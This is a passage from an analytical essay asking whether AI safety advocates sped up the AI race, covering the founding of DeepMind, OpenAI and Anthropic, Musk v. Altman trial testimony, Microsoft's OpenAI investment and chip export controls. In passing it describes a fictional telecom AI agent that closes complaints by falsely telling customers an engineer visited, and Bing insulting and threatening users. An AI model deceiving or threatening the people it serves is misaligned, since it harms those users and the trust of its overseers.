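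An introduction to Thiel was valuable because few investors in 2010 would have funded a company with no product and a goal that most AI scientists considered fanciful. Without it, Legg and Hassabis might have found another backer, started years later, or given up. A delay seems at least as likely as no company, since Legg had already been working toward that goal for seven years.

DeepMind's founding is better evidence that Yudkowsky's social circle mattered than that his warnings did. He could still have introduced Hassabis to Thiel if his warnings had been milder. He had also promoted the singularity in his early years, so he may have passed on enthusiasm as much as fear.

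Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which gave a company whose founders believed in AGI the money and computers of one of the world's richest firms. This worried the people who started OpenAI.

### OpenAI and the fear of Google

In May 2015 Altman was running Y Combinator, a firm that funds and advises startups. He wrote to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he continued, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. The collection *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces this exchange and many later ones.

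A month later, Altman described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it to empower individuals, with safety as a "first-class requirement". Musk agreed to everything, and OpenAI announced its founding that December.

Altman used the usual reply to the critics, that the race is inevitable, as a reason to enter it. Believing this can therefore add a competitor to the race, even if the belief is correct.

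The founders wrote these emails privately and at the time, so the emails are close to smoking-gun evidence that fear of a rival getting AGI first led to OpenAI. They are weaker evidence that the fear came from safety researchers. That claim passes the hoop test, because Musk and Altman had both read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but someone could also distrust Google's power without reading Bostrom. An investigator who was initially 30 percent confident that researchers' ideas made the difference, and who judged the May email five times as likely if they had as if they hadn't, would end up about 68 percent confident.

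In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. This is an unusually direct statement from a founder, but Altman made it more than seven years after OpenAI's founding, while teasing Yudkowsky for having hastened what he feared. Hagey also describes a less direct influence, through conversations between Thiel and Altman about DeepMind's progress that contributed to the idea of OpenAI.

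Early recruits to OpenAI had to weigh their beliefs against higher pay elsewhere. In February 2016 OpenAI offered new staff a salary of $175,000 and an annual bonus of $125,000. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Musk that one candidate was getting $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in stock, and that Facebook's AI laboratory had verbally offered a member of the founding team about $1.25 million a year. Those who accepted less must have wanted something besides immediate pay, although OpenAI also gave some of them a stake in Y Combinator's startups.

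Idealism also helped recruiting. Three days before OpenAI's launch, Musk wrote that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talent. At the 2026 trial he said nonprofit status gave OpenAI "the moral high ground" and a "halo effect", according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk accuses OpenAI's leaders of 'looting the nonprofit' in court testimony* (2026). In a review of Hagey's *The Optimist*, the law professor Tim Wu concluded that Altman had turned Musk's "paranoia" into enormous sums of money. So concern about AI could attract researchers and funding even if some of the people expressing it had other motives.

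OpenAI quickly made hiring researchers more expensive. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's whole staff. OpenAI responded by raising each founding member's salary by $100,000. When Brockman asked in February whether to offer recruits more, Musk told him to go higher and said that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

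Higher salaries do not necessarily mean faster progress, because many of OpenAI's recruits would have worked on AI somewhere else. Ilya Sutskever, its leading scientist, came from Google and might have made similar discoveries there, with more computers. OpenAI most clearly changed who he worked for and what he was trying to build.

Some people worried about AI safety told OpenAI's founders they were making a mistake. In January 2016 a correspondent sent Musk an essay by Scott Alexander on whether AI should be open, and warned that OpenAI's plan to share its research could increase the danger. Sutskever replied that the essay concerned a "hard takeoff", the researchers' term for a very rapid rise in AI capability. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. The founders adopted the researchers' concept and changed how they thought about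 publishing, but kept trying to build AI before Google did.

### Testimony from people with something to gain

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and started a competing company, xAI, in 2023. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of abandoning the nonprofit mission. The judge dismissed his claims on May 18, 2026, after an advisory jury found that he had sued too late. The dismissal did not settle whose account of the founding was true.

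"Without me, it would not exist," Musk said of OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026) reports that he told the court he had come up with the idea and the name, recruited the key people and provided all the initial funding. It also reports him saying that OpenAI existed because Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. Musk said he had then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be and concluded that it would be an open-source nonprofit.

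In the emails, however, Altman proposed the project in May 2015, and Musk answered, "Probably worth a conversation." The two may have talked earlier, but the exchange hardly reads as if Altman were accepting Musk's idea. Musk also testified that he could have started OpenAI as a for-profit and specifically chose not to. Yet in November 2015 he wrote that it would probably be better to have an ordinary corporation with a parallel nonprofit.

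Even an honest witness would struggle to answer such questions. Musk can report what he wanted in 2015, but he can't know what Altman, Sutskever or Google would have done if he had refused to help, and there are no records to check his answer against. He also had reason to prefer one answer, because he was seeking about $150 billion in damages and his claim depended on showing that OpenAI had begun as a charity built on his support.

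OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk why he hadn't started another nonprofit in the eight years since he left OpenAI. Musk answered that he thought he had started one and "they stole it", as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*. When he built another AI company, he made it for-profit. This weakens any claim that he was bound to create something like OpenAI, though he may have changed his mind.

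OpenAI's witnesses had financial interests too. Brockman's stake could be worth more than $30 billion, and Josh Achiam, the company's chief futurist, has one worth more than $50 million. Both described a meeting in February 2018 at which Musk told the staff he was leaving to pursue AGI elsewhere. Achiam said that Musk "wanted to race towards AGI" because he feared what someone else would do with it. Brockman recalled Musk saying that he would not work on safety and that catching up was what mattered, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the trial.

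If they remembered correctly, Musk was racing in the strict sense. Achiam told him in front of the staff that the plan was reckless, partly because nobody knew whether an AI might improve itself overnight into something uncontrollable, and Musk called him a jackass. The same fear of superintelligence may therefore have pushed Musk to hurry and given Achiam a reason to object.

Testimony is more convincing where opponents agree or where documents from the time support it. *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Musk said he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, which had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent". OpenAI's lawyer, trying to discredit him, told jurors that Musk had really cared about winning the AI race with Google (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Both sides therefore treated Google as the rival, though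 they disagreed about whether Musk's motive was noble.

The trial exhibits support them. In a message published by the site Tech Emails, Sutskever told Musk, "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we." In December 2018 Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant at zero and wrote that humanity's future was unfortunately in Hassabis's hands. These messages suggest that both men thought finishing second would be much worse than finishing first.

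In July 2026 Musk told The Economist that his backing for OpenAI had probably sped up the race he hoped to restrain, and he cited Anthropic's later split from OpenAI as one unexpected result (The News International, *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI*, 2026). The admission deserves some weight because people rarely volunteer that their own plan backfired. But like his testimony, it still gives Musk a central role in the story.

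### Anthropic

A group of senior OpenAI staff, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, left around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei has said the group believed that models would keep improving as companies trained them with more computing power, but that scale alone would not make them safe or give them good values. He has denied that they left over Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI or over commercialization as such. He has also said that people who disagree with a company's direction do better to pursue their own than to keep arguing.

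Musk says Anthropic's founders left because they had lost trust in Altman's leadership. He had left OpenAI well before they did and runs a competitor, so his opinion adds little. An episode from 2018 is more helpful. After Achiam argued with Musk, Amodei gave Achiam a golden trophy of a jackass with an inscription urging him never to stop being one "for safety". A joke trophy doesn't explain why Amodei started a company nearly three years later, but it makes it less likely that he took up safety afterwards to justify leaving.

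Anthropic is more closely linked to safety researchers' ideas than the other two companies are, because several of its founders had done safety research. The counterfactual is also easier to picture, since without a disagreement over safety and leadership, most of the founders might have stayed at OpenAI and kept building large models there. Their belief in the danger of AI then increased the number of leading companies, which raises total effort in the Tullock contest. It may also have changed how much care the companies took, because Anthropic was founded partly to show that safety research and commercial success can go together, which gives its rivals a safety standard to match.

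Critics sometimes trace the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a chain back to Yudkowsky. Each link may be plausible, but the whole chain is less certain than any one link. Suppose there was a 50 percent chance that DeepMind would have failed without his help, a 60 percent chance that its failure would have prevented OpenAI, and an 80 percent chance that without OpenAI there would be no Anthropic. The chance that Anthropic depended on his help through this chain would be 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 24 percent. The true figure could be higher, because ideas also reached the later founders directly, through books and friends.

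### A small group in a much smaller field

Some people in the safety community accept much of the critics' case. They argue that safety-minded people were a tiny share of AI researchers in the early 2010s but a large share of those who took AGI seriously. Most AI researchers worked on narrower problems and regarded human-level AI as science fiction. So when someone did try to build AGI, there was a good chance that the founders, early staff or investors had come through the safety community.

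To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 100 of 10,000 AI researchers expect AGI in their lifetimes, and that 40 of those 100 became interested in it by reading about its dangers. Those 40 are only 0.4 percent of the field, but 40 percent of the people likely to start an AGI company. An estimate based on their share of the field would miss most of their influence.

The argument depends on how many of the 40 would have taken AGI seriously anyway, as Legg may well have done. People who already find superintelligence fascinating are also the most likely to read about its dangers, so a founder's reading may be a result of that interest rather than its source.

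The effect should also have shrunk as belief in AGI spread. When thousands of engineers and investors already expect it, persuading one more person changes little. Some who accept that the effect was real in the past reply that a few independent thinkers still have disproportionate influence, because they work out what to build next while other people accept AGI mainly because it has become respectable. Others argue that if safety advocates deserve blame for the founding of these companies, they also deserve credit for the many people now working to prevent catastrophes, most of whom came through the same community.

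### Two histories without safety researchers

The critics argue that without the safety community, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would not exist, at least not in a recognizable form. In their view, large companies would still have improved search, translation and advertising, but nobody would have spent heavily on general AI until much later. The race would have started later and moved more slowly, giving governments more time to prepare.

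Defenders of the safety community have imagined a less comforting version, the "quiet AGI timeline", which also removes the three companies and delays progress. In it, language models appear in cloud computing services as dull but profitable office software, and the public only notices them in a "productivity spring" in 2025. Nobody talks about general intelligence or catastrophe. When a telecom company's AI agent learns to close complaints by falsely telling customers that an engineer has visited, the company apologizes and the industry improves its dashboards.

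Eventually companies discover that much larger models work much better. By 2027 they are spending billions of dollars on them and using far better chips than anyone had in the early 2020s, so progress that began late becomes very fast. Safety research hardly exists, and people gradually hand over decisions to systems they don't understand. The story is openly fiction and comes with a statement that none of it is evidence. It is meant to question the assumption that a world without safety advocates would have been slower and safer.

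The sudden acceleration depends on chips improving while AI companies wait. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, a company that starts six years late can buy eight times as much with the same budget. But AI companies' spending has helped pay for better chips. If they had spent less, chips might have improved more slowly, and the acceleration would have been smaller. The story avoids this problem by having cryptocurrency, other uses of chips and some convenient licensing deals fund the chip industry instead.

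Companies with little connection to safety researchers provide a rough test of both histories. Google started Google Brain, its deep learning team, in 2011. In 2013 it bought a small company formed by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, including Sutskever. Facebook opened an AI laboratory under Yann LeCun later that year. The Chinese search company Baidu set up a deep learning institute in 2013 and in 2014 hired Andrew Ng, who had helped start Google Brain.

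The companies making these investments were competing for researchers because deep learning had become much better at recognizing images and speech, which was useful to businesses with billions of photos and searches to process. Fear of superintelligence can't explain the investments. Ng compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg called such fears "hysterical" and thought disasters such as widespread disease much more likely.

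The critics are wrong if they mean that there would have been no contest without these labs. By 2015 Google and Facebook were spending so much that Musk advised OpenAI to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, to avoid sounding hopeless beside them. A quiet contest also seems unlikely, because companies were already competing openly for famous scientists. This evidence is an imperfect guide to what would have happened without DeepMind, since its success helped to raise interest in the field after 2013.

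We can't tell from these companies' work before 2015 when one of them would have tried to build a very large general-purpose model. OpenAI did not begin with that plan either. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that a lack of key ideas was a bigger obstacle than a lack of huge computer clusters. Brockman testified that the founders realized only in 2017 that they needed computing power most. That same year, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google therefore had the method, the chips and the money. The founders' belief in AGI brought the race forward only if it led OpenAI to use the transformer on a large scale before Google would have.

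## ChatGPT and the contest between Microsoft and Google

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 set off a contest between Microsoft and Google that is probably the strongest evidence that commerce drives the AI race. The two companies already competed in search, email and cloud computing, and neither was founded out of worry about AI. Lawsuits have since made public much of what Microsoft's leaders wrote to each other before they invested in OpenAI, so we don't have to guess their motives from press releases.

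### Microsoft hears about AGI and declines to pay

Microsoft began supplying OpenAI with cheap computing power in 2016. OpenAI paid $10 million for $60 million worth of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*. Microsoft expected to lose $15 million on the deal over three years, and OpenAI was using up its allowance twice as fast as planned. In August 2017, after OpenAI's software won a match at the video game Dota 2, Altman asked for far more computing power, worth about $300 million at list prices. He said the work would lead to major breakthroughs in AI.

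Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told colleagues in January 2018 that Musk was telling everyone OpenAI was close to "some big AGI breakthroughs". Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, replied that he was "highly skeptical" and complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", the chips used to train AI. Jason Zander, a cloud executive, had already calculated that the deal would cost Microsoft about $150 million, which made it "a non-starter". Microsoft turned OpenAI down, and OpenAI rented computers from Google for the Dota project instead.

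The executives did worry that refusing could lose them a customer and its technology to a rival. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) reports that Zander's worst case was that OpenAI would move to Amazon's cloud and then produce a big innovation that it shared with Microsoft's competition.

The episode is informative because the prospect of AGI was a reason to make the deal, but Microsoft's leaders rejected it because it made no financial sense. They had already heard an OpenAI founder's most dramatic claim. They might have doubted that AGI was imminent and still thought it would matter one day, but that belief was too weak to make them pay.

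### Scott's email and the first billion

By June 2019 Scott had changed his mind about OpenAI. On June 12 he sent Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, an email that later became evidence in the US government's antitrust case against Google. The exchange, Nadella and Scott's *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019), concerns BERT, Google's language model. Even though Microsoft could follow Google's design, it needed about six months to train its own copy of the large version because its computing systems were not good enough. Meanwhile, Google put BERT into products and began work on larger models.

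Scott could already see the results in Google Search, which had improved by 10 percentage points on a measure of question answering that Microsoft tracked, and in Gmail, whose auto-complete was "getting scarily good". He wrote that he had become "very, very worried" and that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, and said it explained why he wanted to do the deal.

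The readable parts of the email do not mention AGI. Other private documents from that summer also give business reasons. In a June memo, Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board to approve a $1 billion investment. Scott warned that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results and that building its own program would be "time-consuming and risky", according to GeekWire's report of the 2026 trial. He also wanted a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what kind of computers to build. In July, Hood wrote that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make its real money from Azure, according to GeekWire's review of more than 200 court documents.

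AGI appeared instead in the public announcement of the deal on July 22, where Altman called it "the most important technological development in human history". But the contract made Microsoft the preferred partner for selling any OpenAI technology short of AGI, Fortune (2019) reported. A later version of the partnership included a clause, removed only in 2026, that could have cut Microsoft off from new models if OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI. These would have been strange terms for Nadella to accept if he had thought of AGI as a prize that would decide everything.

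Suppose an investigator is initially 30 percent confident that belief in such a prize made the difference to the investment. If private documents would be four times as likely to leave out AGI when that belief didn't matter as when it did, the omission lowers the investigator's confidence to about 10 percent. This may be too low, because much of Scott's email remains redacted and executives would probably make business arguments to a finance-minded board whatever else they believed.

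The email also contains some evidence for the critics. Scott was impressed by the "scale of their ambition" at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain, and he thought this ambition was driving improvements in everything from chips to data centers. People who believed in AGI had founded two of those three organizations, and Scott could worry about what they had built without sharing their belief.

### From $1 billion to $13 billion

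Within six months of the 2019 deal, Microsoft and OpenAI had built a supercomputer that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model. In March 2021, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more, an investment it did not disclose until 2023. The companies began negotiating a further $10 billion in mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released. Microsoft's interest in OpenAI therefore predated ChatGPT, though ChatGPT's success made the investment look much safer.

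OpenAI was under commercial pressure too. Mira Murati, then one of its vice presidents, testified that Altman had said reaching a revenue goal of $100 million in 2022 was important to keep Microsoft's money coming. In planning documents from early 2023, Microsoft targeted a return of $92 billion, about seven times its investment of about $13 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

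Nadella also feared coming second. In an April 2022 email, he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, according to GeekWire. In the early 1980s, IBM had let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computers, and Microsoft later became far more important in that market than IBM. That history gave Nadella reason to believe that losing control of a technology would be very costly, even if he did not expect an intelligence explosion.

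### Google's "code red"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free "research preview". It reached 100 million users within two months. In late January, Altman told Nadella that OpenAI had 6 million daily users, the most it could serve, and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. Nadella had already urged him to start charging soon. OpenAI introduced a $20 monthly subscription on February 1, about a week after Microsoft announced its new investment.

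Google had more to lose than Microsoft. Most of its revenue came from advertising, mainly on search pages, and a chatbot that answered questions directly might give people less reason to visit them. In December 2022, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023. Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine the next day, with OpenAI's technology built in.

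On February 8, news spread that a Google advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell nearly 8 percent that day, which cut its market value by about $100 billion. The Nasdaq index fell less than 2 percent, so most of the drop was specific to Alphabet. An event study like this can't show what investors expected AI to become, but worry about Google's search business is enough to explain the fall.

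Other companies soon joined in. Meta released its LLaMA language model to researchers later in February, and Baidu presented its Ernie chatbot in March. In April, Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind. The journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* that researchers at Google and Meta had asked for more computing power after GPT-3 appeared, but that their leaders showed little interest until ChatGPT came out.

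Framing does not easily explain this timing. Executives at these companies had had years to read about superintelligence, and since 2020 they could see from GPT-3 what larger language models could do. Then, in late 2022, millions of people started using a competing product. That is a much simpler explanation than executives suddenly coming to believe that the race had a decisive prize.

Commercial pressure also led companies to take risks. Microsoft launched the new Bing quickly in 2023, and within days it was insulting and threatening some of its users. This is what we would expect if the reply to the critics is right. But a faulty search engine is a much smaller danger than losing control of a superintelligent AI, so Microsoft's haste doesn't show that it would have accepted the larger risk.

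### What Microsoft's witnesses said

Nadella and Scott testified in May 2026 at the Musk v. Altman trial, where Musk accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI abandon its charitable mission. Nadella said the funding had been commercially motivated from the start and was not a charitable gift, according to Quartz (2026). He called the large investment a "one-way door". Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so it had to take computing power from its own AI teams.

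Scott gave a slightly different account. He said Google's new chips and other advances were leaving Microsoft behind. But he also said he saw nothing on a visit to OpenAI that fitted Microsoft's commercial interests, and that Microsoft later invested without expecting a profit, as KTVU reported. His account and Hood's emails could both be accurate if Microsoft expected to earn money by selling computing power and improving Azure, rather than from its stake in OpenAI.

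Both men worked for a defendant, and an ordinary business deal was easier to defend than a takeover of a charity. Their testimony is useful mainly because it agrees with what they and their colleagues wrote in 2019, years before Musk sued.

### Why the product came from OpenAI

Commerce doesn't fully explain the contest, because the product that started it came from OpenAI, whose founders wanted to stop Google from reaching AGI first. OpenAI kept pursuing AGI as it grew. Altman said in 2024 that he didn't care whether the company spent $500 million or $50 billion a year as long as it could pay its bills, because "we're making AGI" (Fortune, 2024). Microsoft could invest in this work for ordinary business reasons only because OpenAI's founders had already started it out of concern about who would build AGI.

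Nadella testified that Gates wanted Microsoft to develop AI in-house. That effort would probably have taken longer and depended more on following Google, given how long Microsoft took to copy BERT. Google had less reason to risk its profitable search pages while no rival was forcing it to.

Other chatbots were already on the way. Google had announced LaMDA, a language model designed for conversation, in 2021. Two of its leading developers left that year and founded Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. Hao argues that only OpenAI could have started the race to build enormous models. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks she overstates OpenAI's role, since computing power kept getting cheaper. His view fits the development of these other chatbots better. OpenAI may have brought the contest forward by months or a few years,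 but once a popular chatbot threatened search, Microsoft and Google had plenty of reason to compete.

### The dispute over human feedback

Ngo makes a different complaint in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026). He argues that safety researchers did much of the technical work that made chatbots useful and justified it as alignment research. He also criticizes his own past behavior; he worked on safety at DeepMind before joining OpenAI in 2021.

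The dispute centers on reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model first learns to predict text, which doesn't necessarily make it good at following instructions. In RLHF, people compare several of the model's answers and choose the ones they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices and scores each new answer. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

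Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and others developed an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017 and used it to teach a simulated figure to do backflips. They hoped to help people guide AI systems whose goals were hard to write down. Amodei then wanted stronger language models, partly so that people could have meaningful conversations with them about human values. OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT, which followed instructions much better.

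Ngo also points to WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the internet. Some OpenAI researchers considered it safety work because a model that could look things up might be more honest. A member of the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF training but dropped the unreliable browsing.

Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, disputes how much it mattered. In a passage Ngo quotes, Christiano says ChatGPT's effect would have been "very similar" if OpenAI had instead used supervised learning, training the model to imitate examples of good conversations. He also argues that avoiding RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, making progress slower at first but more abrupt later.

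Ngo answers with a result from InstructGPT. Raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, to those from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. This shows that further training could matter more than a hundredfold increase in size. It is less clear that the result refutes Christiano. OpenAI's sentence called the larger model only a GPT-3 model, and Ngo added that it had received supervised training. If it was the original GPT-3, the test did not compare RLHF with supervised learning. The researcher Beth Barnes has also suggested to Ngo that training on the raters' preferences probably exaggerated the result.

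His other evidence is suggestive. Ngo says the new Bing was not trained with RLHF, which may explain its strange behavior. Demis Hassabis, reflecting on a DeepMind chatbot called Sparrow, said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." But Microsoft still released Bing, so a company could enter the market without RLHF. RLHF probably made ChatGPT more pleasant and reliable, and so more popular, but nobody has measured how many fewer people would have used a version with only supervised training.

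If Ngo is right, safety researchers sped up the race through their choice of which techniques to develop and for whom, which had little to do with framing. RLHF would have improved ChatGPT just as much if its inventors had described AI in mild language. Framing could have contributed indirectly by attracting safety-minded researchers to OpenAI, but ChatGPT would have been no less useful if they had stopped talking about superintelligence in 2022.

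### "Someone else would do it anyway"

Ngo does not remember how the ChatGPT team justified its launch on safety grounds, but he expects they thought someone else would release a similar product if they didn't. He objects that the group most likely to do so was another set of safety-minded researchers reasoning the same way. DeepMind, for example, made a serious push to build large language models after Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, arrived from OpenAI in 2019. Anthropic had built a chatbot before ChatGPT came out but held it back.

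Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of these three labs has a 70 percent chance of releasing a popular chatbot within a year, and that all other companies together have a 30 percent chance. If the chances are independent, the probability that somebody releases one is 1 − 0.3³ × 0.7, or about 98 percent. If one lab holds back, the probability falls only to about 94 percent, so each lab can tell itself that holding back is pointless. If all three hold back, it falls to 30 percent.

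Ngo therefore suggests that people should act as if they were choosing for a much wider group. He compares the usual reasoning to that of an investor who believes the stock market is in a bubble but plans to profit and sell just in time. Each person who does this makes the bubble bigger. He also thinks such arguments are easy to distort, because people can always imagine a worse history in which they had done nothing. Altman, for instance, argued that faster progress would be safer because it would leave less unused computing power for a sudden jump later. Ngo stopped believing this argument was sincere when he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories.

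The objection is weaker when the other companies don't share the researchers' concerns. If the chance that an outside company releases a chatbot is 90 percent instead of 30, restraint by all three labs lowers the overall probability only from over 99 percent to 90. Character.AI had already opened its chatbots to the public, and Google had LaMDA, so 90 percent may be closer to the truth over a few years, though perhaps not for 2022 alone. Ngo does not claim to know whether speeding up AI was bad for the world. He is more confident that researchers who achieve the opposite of what they intended should not be trusted with great power.

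## The US controls on chip exports to China of October 2022

On October 7, 2022, less than two months before ChatGPT came out, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Commercial motives can't explain this decision, because it took customers away from American companies. Nvidia earned 21 percent of its revenue in China that year, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials.

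The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that warnings about existential risk encourage the idea of an arms race with China, and that this idea has influenced increasingly aggressive export controls. The October 2022 controls are a good test of this charge because several of the officials behind them had recently been AI policy researchers.

### What the rule restricted

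One part of the rule required a license to export advanced chips, or computers containing them, to China, and the department would normally refuse it. The requirement also covered many foreign-made chips, because the United States claims control over goods made abroad with American technology under its "foreign direct product rule". Almost every advanced chip depends on such technology, so a factory in Taiwan could not freely sell the restricted chips to China either.

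The other part of the controls made it harder for China to produce advanced chips itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), lists the thresholds. Suppliers needed a license to equip Chinese factories that made advanced processors of the 16- or 14-nanometer generation or smaller, working memory of 18 nanometers or less, or flash storage with at least 128 layers. Americans also needed a license to help such factories with their work.

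The Biden administration tightened the controls in 2023 and 2024, but they were looser by 2026. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a much more powerful chip than Biden's officials had allowed. In the first half of 2026 Chris McGuire, who worked on the original controls, said on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* that the government seemed to have approved some sales. He didn't think any H200s had shipped. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, expect the sales to help Chinese companies train AI in the short term without ending China's effort to replace American chips.

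### The reasons the government gave

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security explained its reasons in the rule itself, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It said China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions, improve autonomous weapons, design nuclear and hypersonic missiles, and monitor its citizens. It also cited "military-civil fusion", a Chinese policy of sharing technology between companies and the armed forces, which makes it hard to tell who will end up using a chip.

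In this explanation, the department described AI as one use of powerful computers and noted that China intends to lead the world in AI by 2030. It did not mention AGI, superintelligence or an intelligence explosion. When it updated the controls a year later, it gave AI models more attention, but its concern was still that they could improve weapons and help China overtake the American military (Federal Register, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023).

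The Commerce Department's omission of AGI is weak evidence that belief in AGI didn't drive the controls. The department's legal authority rests on national security and foreign policy, and officials can defend a rule more easily by pointing to existing weapons than by predicting superintelligence. Suppose an investigator is initially 30 percent confident that belief in AGI made the difference. If the department would have left AGI out 90 percent of the time when that belief made the difference and 99 percent of the time when it didn't, the omission lowers the investigator's confidence only to 28 percent. Microsoft's private emails about OpenAI were more informative because the people who wrote them had less reason to choose their words for a court.

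### Sullivan's speech

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, announced the new approach on September 16, three weeks before the rule. He said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). Commerce officials linked the new controls to this phrase at a briefing on October 13, according to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022).

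A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the change could matter. Suppose the best chips double in speed with each generation, and a generation lasts two years. If China can always buy chips two generations old, its chips will stay a quarter as fast as the best. If the United States instead bans the export of anything faster than today's best chip and never raises the limit, the best chips China can buy will be half as fast as the best after two years and a sixteenth as fast after eight.

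Sullivan's phrase referred to "foundational" technologies such as processors and memory chips. It sounds like something a believer in a decisive strategic advantage might say, because it puts no limit on how large the lead should be. But he listed AI with quantum computing and microelectronics, and called leadership in biotechnology and clean energy a national security imperative too. His example of what export controls could achieve was Russia, which had resorted to using chips from dishwashers in military equipment.

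Sullivan gave AI a larger role in an early 2026 interview, The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China*. He said that even before ChatGPT, officials "had conviction that AI was going to transform basically everything" and that computing power was central to an advantage in it. This may be true, but by 2026 the account also reflected well on those officials.

### From think tanks to the White House

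Researchers were already studying chips as a point of control before Biden took office. At the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank then led by Jason Matheny, Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan co-wrote reports urging the United States and its allies to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up, recommended export controls in a 750-page report in 2021. McGuire led research at the commission. Gregory Allen, an export-control expert at another think tank, told The Wire China that CSET and the commission were the two most influential institutions outside government on the subject.

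By the end of 2021, Matheny, Buchanan, Chhabra, Khan and McGuire had all joined the Biden administration. Former officials describe Chhabra as a key architect of the policy who secured cooperation from four departments. The claim that researchers influenced the controls passes a demanding hoop test, because the researchers proposed the policy in advance and then held jobs that let them carry it out.

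Most of them, however, were not known for warning about superintelligence. Buchanan had studied cyber operations and the security dilemma, and McGuire had worked on nuclear arms control. The Wire China describes the work outside government as a search for ways to ensure American dominance of AI. A critic could fairly say that governance researchers encouraged rivalry with China, but their argument was about national power and did not depend on AI escaping human control.

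Safety-minded researchers had a clearer influence through technical work, not framing, as they did with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In a late 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan says the strongest technical signal came from a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic. Scaling laws describe how AI models improve as developers train them with more computing power. GPT-3 then provided further evidence.

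### What the officials believed about AGI

Buchanan gave the account most helpful to the critics in March 2025, on The Ezra Klein Show episode *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*. He expected AI close to AGI within a few years, quite likely during Trump's second term, and thought keeping the US lead was fundamental to national security. He said export controls were appealing because they could slow China and give the United States a lead, which he hoped it would use for safety and coordination instead of rushing ahead.

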